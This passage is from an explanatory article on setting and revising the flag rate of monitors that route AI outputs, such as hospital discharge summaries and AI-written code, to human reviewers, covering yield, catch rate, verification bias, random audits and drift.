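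The simulation also favours AI by allowing 20 minutes for ordinary reviewers to check earned and unearned income. Chohlas-Wood cites a state whose reviewers did both checks in under five minutes a case. At that pace, the cost ratio could fall below two, although such quick checks might fix fewer errors. The simulation also omits the cost of building the AI system and assumes the correction rate stays the same however many flags reviewers receive. It doesn't measure the effect on applicants, who could face delays or requests for more documents when their cases are wrongly flagged.

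### A deployed monitor of AI outputs

No deployed service that flags AI outputs for human review appears to publish both its flag rate and its yield. OpenAI's automated code reviewer comes closest. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) presents it as a way to check AI-written code, which programmers now produce faster than people can thoroughly review. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer checks every code change proposed inside OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive.

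ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's account of its AI code reviewer. According to the summary, the reviewer's designers preferred a high yield to a high catch rate so that developers would keep trusting it. Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. If they did so only when a comment was right, the yield was at least 52.7%. But developers may also accept wrong suggestions, and Trębacz names over-reliance on the reviewer as a new risk. Outsiders can't work out the flag rate without knowing what share of code changes receive a comment.

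### The cases compared

The yields in this table measure different things, so a higher figure doesn't mean a better monitor.

| Case | Flag rate | Yield | Correction rate | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Korom and colleagues | 35% to 45% of visits started red | 68% for treatment flags left red | Unknown; red visits fell by about 40% during the visit | 13% fewer treatment errors |
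| AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues | Not given | Unknown; 92% of red flags gave appropriate advice | Unknown; clinicians followed 20% of red flags fully and 57% partly | No clear change in treatment failures |
| PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues | 0.9% of examinations | At least 9% | Unknown; radiologists accepted 48% of prompts | 204 cancers found after prompts |
| SNAP simulation, Chohlas-Wood | Varies by state | 80% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) | 26 of 27 jurisdictions below a 6% error rate |
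| OpenAI code reviewer, ZenML | Not given | Not given | Unknown; developers changed code after 53% of comments | Developers' reactions |

The two field studies also differ in how often each person saw a flag. The radiologists each saw about one prompt a month on average, while a typical clinician at Penda had about 14 red visits a week. Penda's clinicians still came to resolve more of their red flags, but only after the software became faster and managers began coaching them and tracking their responses. The main part of the study lasted seven weeks, too short to tell whether they would keep responding at that rate.

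## Setting, checking and revising a flag rate

A team that installs an error monitor has to choose a flag rate before it has any results of its own, then find out whether the choice was right. For example, if a hospital's AI system drafts 400 discharge summaries a day and clinicians have 120 minutes a day to check them at four minutes each, they can check 30 summaries, or 7.5%.

### Choosing the first flag rate

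The hospital has to define an error before it can count errors, because the definition can change the base error rate severalfold. Fox and colleagues advise buyers of AI scribes to ask what instrument produced a vendor's error rate and whether they can see that instrument. This hospital counts a summary as wrong if it contains a mistake about diagnosis, medicines or follow-up that a doctor would correct before sending the summary.

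The next step is to set the threshold probability, *p*. The ward doctors would read up to eight summaries to find one such error and the managers would read up to 12, so *p* is between 8.3% (1 in 12) and 12.5% (1 in 8).

To find the flag rate that *p* implies, the hospital runs the monitor silently for a few weeks while clinicians check samples from each part of its ranking. Suppose an average day looks like this:

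| Rank by suspicion | Summaries | Wrong summaries | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 21–30 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 31–50 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 51–90 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 91–400 | 310 | 4 | 1.3% |

Yield stays above both groups' thresholds through the 50th summary and then drops below them, so the doctors and the managers would both want 50 flags a day. Clinicians can check only 30, so the hospital uses the lower number and flags 30. If *p* had been 25%, the lower number would have been 20 flags, and the clinicians should have spent the other 40 minutes on something else.

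The gap between 50 and 30 checks is a reason to add reviewer time. Reviewers would find three errors in another 20 checks, which would take 80 minutes, or about 27 minutes per error. The doctors would accept up to 32 minutes per error and the managers up to 48.

The pilot can be short, because the hospital only needs to know whether the 30th flag is worth checking. If clinicians check 100 summaries ranked 21 to 30 and find 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the yield runs from 13% to 29%, and its low end is just above the doctors' threshold. Those checks take six hours and 40 minutes. If clinicians fix only 80% of the errors flagged to them, the thresholds rise to between 10% and 16%, which still allows 30 flags.

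Finally, the hospital reserves five of the 30 checks for auditing summaries drawn at random from those the monitor didn't flag. That leaves 25 flags a day, a flag rate of 6.25%. Reviewers find about nine of the 20 errors by checking the flagged summaries, a yield of 36%, and 11 errors remain among the 375 unflagged summaries. The five daily audits find about one error a week, whereas five more flags would have found about one a day. The hospital accepts that loss to learn how many errors the monitor misses.

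### Why checked flags can't show the catch rate

After 60 days, the clinicians have checked 1,500 flags and found 540 errors. Those numbers give the yield but not the catch rate, which also depends on errors in summaries that nobody checked. Medical studies of screening tests have the same problem when the patients who get a biopsy are mostly those who screened positive. Researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias.

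In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the other patients with each scan result have cancer at the same rate, there are about 117 cancers in all, and the scan caught 57% of them.

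The same correction works for a monitor whose flags all get checked. If reviewers find *E* errors among the flags and *a* errors in *k* random audits, and there are *U* unflagged outputs, then

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{E}{E + U \times a/k}$$

Over 60 days the hospital has 22,500 unflagged summaries. Suppose it audits 300 of them and finds nine errors. Scaled up to all 22,500, that is about 675 missed errors. The monitor caught 540, so its estimated catch rate is 44%. Without this scaling, the rate would appear to be 98% (540 of 549).

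The corrected figure is uncertain because it is based on few errors. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 patients with normal scans would raise the scan's catch rate from 77% to 87%. They also discuss a published study of a cervical screening test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100%. One missed case would have cut that to 70%. The hospital's nine errors in 300 audits are compatible with a true rate between 1.4% and 5.6%, so the monitor's catch rate could be from about 30% to 63%.

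The correction also depends on choosing the audits at random. If the hospital checked only unflagged summaries that a family doctor had complained about, it would greatly overestimate the number of missed errors. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, describe a study of three prostate cancer tests in which 221 men tested negative on all three. Only one of them had a biopsy, and he had it because software had detected something on his scan. Day and colleagues repeat a recommendation that researchers verify a randomly chosen share of people with negative results.

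Clinicians should not know which summaries are audits. People overlook more errors when they expect few, so the hospital mixes the five audits with the 25 flags, without labels.

AI outputs can contain many errors even after a strict check. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts measurements of crystals from research papers. Its automatic checks stopped 402 of 816 extracted values. The researchers then compared 112 of the accepted values with a hand-made reference and found 30 defective. Those 112 values came from three dense papers that the researchers regard as a stress test, so the usual defect rate is probably lower.

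### How many unflagged outputs to audit

If a random audit of *n* outputs finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule of three for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. The exact limit is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 300 audits find no errors, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 0.99%. One error would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three to about 2.6%.

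Even if at most 1% of unflagged summaries contain errors, the monitor may miss a substantial share of all errors. The hospital has 375 unflagged summaries a day, so a 1% limit would allow almost four missed errors a day. With nine errors caught a day, the catch rate could be as low as about 71%.

Lower limits quickly require many more audits. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that an upper limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 audits with no errors. At five a day, that would take the hospital about 20 months (599 days). Lijo works through a case in which reviewers should stop checking AI drafts once fewer than 0.85% are wrong. Showing that takes 352 consecutive drafts with no errors.

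These limits hold only if the team fixes the number of audits in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions* points out that a team that uses the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential method, which allows for repeated looks at the data. Trying several cut-offs and keeping the one that looks best causes a similar problem. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) handles this by assigning pilot tasks to cut-offs at random, having experts check answers that each cut-off would release, and testing all the cut-offs together.

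Measuring an error rate takes more audits than showing that the rate isn't high. To estimate a rate near 3% to within one percentage point, the hospital would need about 1,100 audits, which would take more than seven months at five a day.

An early round of audits can show which records to audit next. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a pilot audit of 350 AI-labelled LinkedIn records found 62 missed cases and eight false positives, so the method assigned the next round of audits to unflagged records.

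A second model can also help choose which outputs to audit. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease. A cheaper model checked each claim in the answers against European guidelines. Without seeing any model's verdict, a doctor then judged 100 claims that the cheaper model had accepted and found five wrong.

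The 100 claims weren't a simple random sample. Another model had rechecked 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. The doctor judged all 11, of which three were wrong, and 89 of the other 289, of which two were wrong. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

$$\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11} = 3.2\%$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Disputed claims were wrong about 12 times as often as the others, so they are a good place to spend extra checks, as long as the team weights the results.

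The 3.2% that Masimov and colleagues call a miss rate is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, so it doesn't mean that the verifier caught 96.8% of errors. They estimate that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. The verifier correctly flagged another 284 wrong claims, which suggests that it caught only about 39% of errors, though the confidence interval allows anything from 23% to 75%. The counts include repeats of the same claim in different runs. Between 45% and 51% of the verifier's flags pointed to real errors, depending on how it searched the guidelines.

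### Deciding when review can stop

Some teams have a fixed batch of outputs and want to stop reviewing once few enough errors remain. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, using records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, a language model decided whether the patient had started a new line of treatment. Clinicians had already judged the same drug changes, so the researchers could simulate the review.

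Their method calculates confidence from how often clinicians have overturned similar decisions. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence, and the method uses their answers to update the confidence for the other patients. If *C* is the chance that all of a patient's decisions are right, the estimated share of patients with an error is the sum of 1 − *C* over the unreviewed patients, divided by the total number of patients.

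The simulated reviewers had to check 44.6% of patients to get the share of all patients with a remaining error down to 5%. They had to check 62.2% when they followed the model's own stated confidence and 81.9% when they chose at random. With a perfect ranking, they would have had to check 29.8%.

A real team couldn't stop at 44.6%, because it wouldn't know that it had reached the target. It would have to continue until the estimate fell to 5%, which typically happened after reviewers had checked 56% of patients. By then the true figure was 2.1%, and it didn't exceed 5% in any of the 100 simulated groups. The estimate based on the model's stated confidence didn't reach 5% until reviewers had checked 84%. Calibration therefore saved a lot of work, but the evidence comes from one small set of patients.

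For a continuing stream of outputs, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cut-off that moves as reviewers find errors. Reviewers check every flagged output and a small random share of the rest. An error in a random check moves the cut-off a long way towards flagging more outputs, because it represents many errors that nobody saw. An error among the flagged outputs moves it slightly towards flagging fewer, and correct outputs don't move it. Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles close to a target the team chooses. A batch version updates the cut-off once a day.

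Gibbs and colleagues prove that this works however poor the monitor's scores are, although they assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Poor scores lead to more checks, so the rule may require more review time than is available. If the hospital wanted to miss no more than 20% of errors, it would need about 90 flags a day, which would take six hours to check. The last 40 of those flags would have a yield of 7.5%, below both groups' thresholds.

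### Comparing two monitors when each comparison uses up checks

Suppose a vendor offers the hospital a second monitor. To compare it with the first, clinicians need to check the summaries that only one monitor flags, because those that both flag can't show which is better. These checks leave less time for the ordinary queue.

Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, count that time in the comparison. They worked with software that detects attacks on computer networks. The existing queue contained the cases the software was least sure about. A new method would replace up to a third of them with cases whose predictions looked unusual compared with the predictions for their neighbours in the network.

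PairAudit tests whether a new review queue would correct more errors than the old one. It pairs each case the new queue would add with one it would remove, and reviewers check both cases in randomly chosen pairs. A pair favours the new queue if only the new case was an error, and the old queue if only the old case was. After each batch, the method estimates the chance that switching the remaining cases would correct more errors. It switches if that chance is at least 95% and at least three pairs have favoured one queue or the other. It keeps the old queue if the chance falls below 5%, or if the result is still unclear when reviewers have used about half the budget.

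In the four main tests, PairAudit took 72 to 144 checks on average to reach a decision, or 5% to 7% of the budget. It switched to the new queue every time, and the new queue corrected more errors on average, even though the comparison used some of the checks. In one test, the number of corrected errors rose from 225 to 328 in 2,531 checks.

In a test on a network of physics researchers, PairAudit also rejected a bad new queue after 66 checks. Reviewers would have corrected 1,120 errors with the old queue and 863 with the new one. With PairAudit, they would have corrected 1,097, which is 23 fewer than with the old queue, whereas using the new queue throughout would have meant 257 fewer. These results come from stored data with correct labels. The researchers who ran the tests chose them retrospectively, and they describe the 95% as a working estimate rather than a guarantee.

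A small team will usually need longer. Suppose the hospital's two monitors each flag 25 summaries a day and agree on 15. If 20% of the old monitor's other 10 flags are right and 30% of the new one's are, the new monitor would catch one more error a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard significance test, clinicians would need to check about 290 pairs of unshared flags, with one flag from each monitor in each pair. They could check the 15 shared flags, seven pairs and one random audit each day, and finish in about six weeks.

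### Fixed cut-offs and fixed budgets when the error rate drifts

The AI's base error rate can change after a software update or when the hospital starts to admit different patients. If the cut-off is fixed, the number of flags then changes too. Fixing the number of flags instead keeps the workload the same, but the catch rate changes. The table shows both cases for the hospital, assuming that the monitor scores right and wrong summaries as it did before.

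| Wrong summaries a day | Fixed cut-off: flags a day | Fixed cut-off: yield | 25 flags: yield | 25 flags: catch rate | 25 flags: errors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2.5%) | 21 | 22% | 20% | 49% | 5 |
| 20 (5%) | 25 | 36% | 36% | 45% | 11 |
| 40 (10%) | 33 | 54% | 60% | 37% | 25 |

When the error rate doubles, the fixed cut-off still catches 45% of errors, provided that clinicians read every flag, but they would need 33 checks for flags alone. With a fixed budget of 25 flags, the yield rises to 60%, which looks like an improvement, but the number of missed errors more than doubles.

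Hospitals with a fixed cut-off had this problem in 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained about the number. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the added alerts may have been right. A fixed number of alerts would have protected the nurses' time but left about 400 more high-scoring patients a day without one.

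As an AI improves, its monitor should flag fewer outputs. If only 2.5% of summaries were wrong, errors would soon turn up in fewer than 10% of the summaries ranked below the 25th, so a monitor with a 10% threshold would flag about 25 a day instead of 50. In simulated data, Manoj and colleagues found that 85% of their software's flags were right when 15% of values were wrong, but only 55% were right when 5% of values were wrong. They advise retuning an error detector as the system it checks improves.

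The hospital can combine the two rules by flagging up to 25 of the most suspicious summaries, but none with less than a 10% chance of error. The maximum limits the reviewers' workload when errors rise, and the minimum keeps them from spending time on low-risk summaries when errors fall. The minimum works only while the monitor's scores stay calibrated, and the hospital can use the results of past checks to confirm that they are.

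### Figures to track and when to act on them

Four figures show whether the flag rate still suits the hospital.

| Figure | Lower the flag rate if | Raise it if | Retire the monitor if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of the lowest-scoring flags | It falls below *p* | It is above *p* and reviewers have time | Even the top flags find no more errors than a simpler way of choosing |
| Correction rate | It falls so far with added flags that they no longer pay | It holds up during a trial with more flags | Reviewers fix too few errors to justify checking even the top flags |
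| Time per flag | It rises | It falls | Even the top flags take too long for each error fixed |
| Errors among unflagged outputs | They fall and yield falls too | They rise and yield rises too | They are as common as errors among flagged outputs |

The hospital should read yield and the error rate among unflagged summaries together. If both rise, the AI is probably making more errors, and the hospital needs more checks. If both fall, the AI has probably improved. If yield falls while the error rate among unflagged summaries rises, the monitor has become worse at distinguishing summaries with errors from those without. The hospital should then recalibrate or replace the monitor, because flagging more summaries would mostly add work.

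The time each check takes affects both capacity and the threshold *p*. If a check took six minutes instead of four, clinicians could do only 20 a day, and *p* would rise to between 12.5% and 19%. If it took three minutes, they could do 40, and *p* would fall to between 6% and 9%.

The correction rate needs its own audit. When a clinician wrongly dismisses a flag, the log records it as a false flag, which makes both the yield and the correction rate misleading. A second clinician could spend 80 minutes a month rereading 20 dismissed flags without seeing the first clinician's decisions.

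Monthly reviews are more reliable than daily ones because daily results vary more by chance. With 25 flags a day and an average yield of 36%, reviewers could find anywhere from four to 14 errors in a day. The hospital should act before the monthly review if the number of flags jumps or a missed error harms a patient.

The hospital should also compare the monitor with a simpler way of choosing which summaries to check. Suppose clinicians could find eight errors a day by checking the 25 summaries that list the most medicines, while the monitor finds nine. The extra error is worth 32 to 48 minutes of reviewer time. If running and maintaining the monitor takes more time than that each day, the hospital should retire it and choose summaries by the number of medicines they list.
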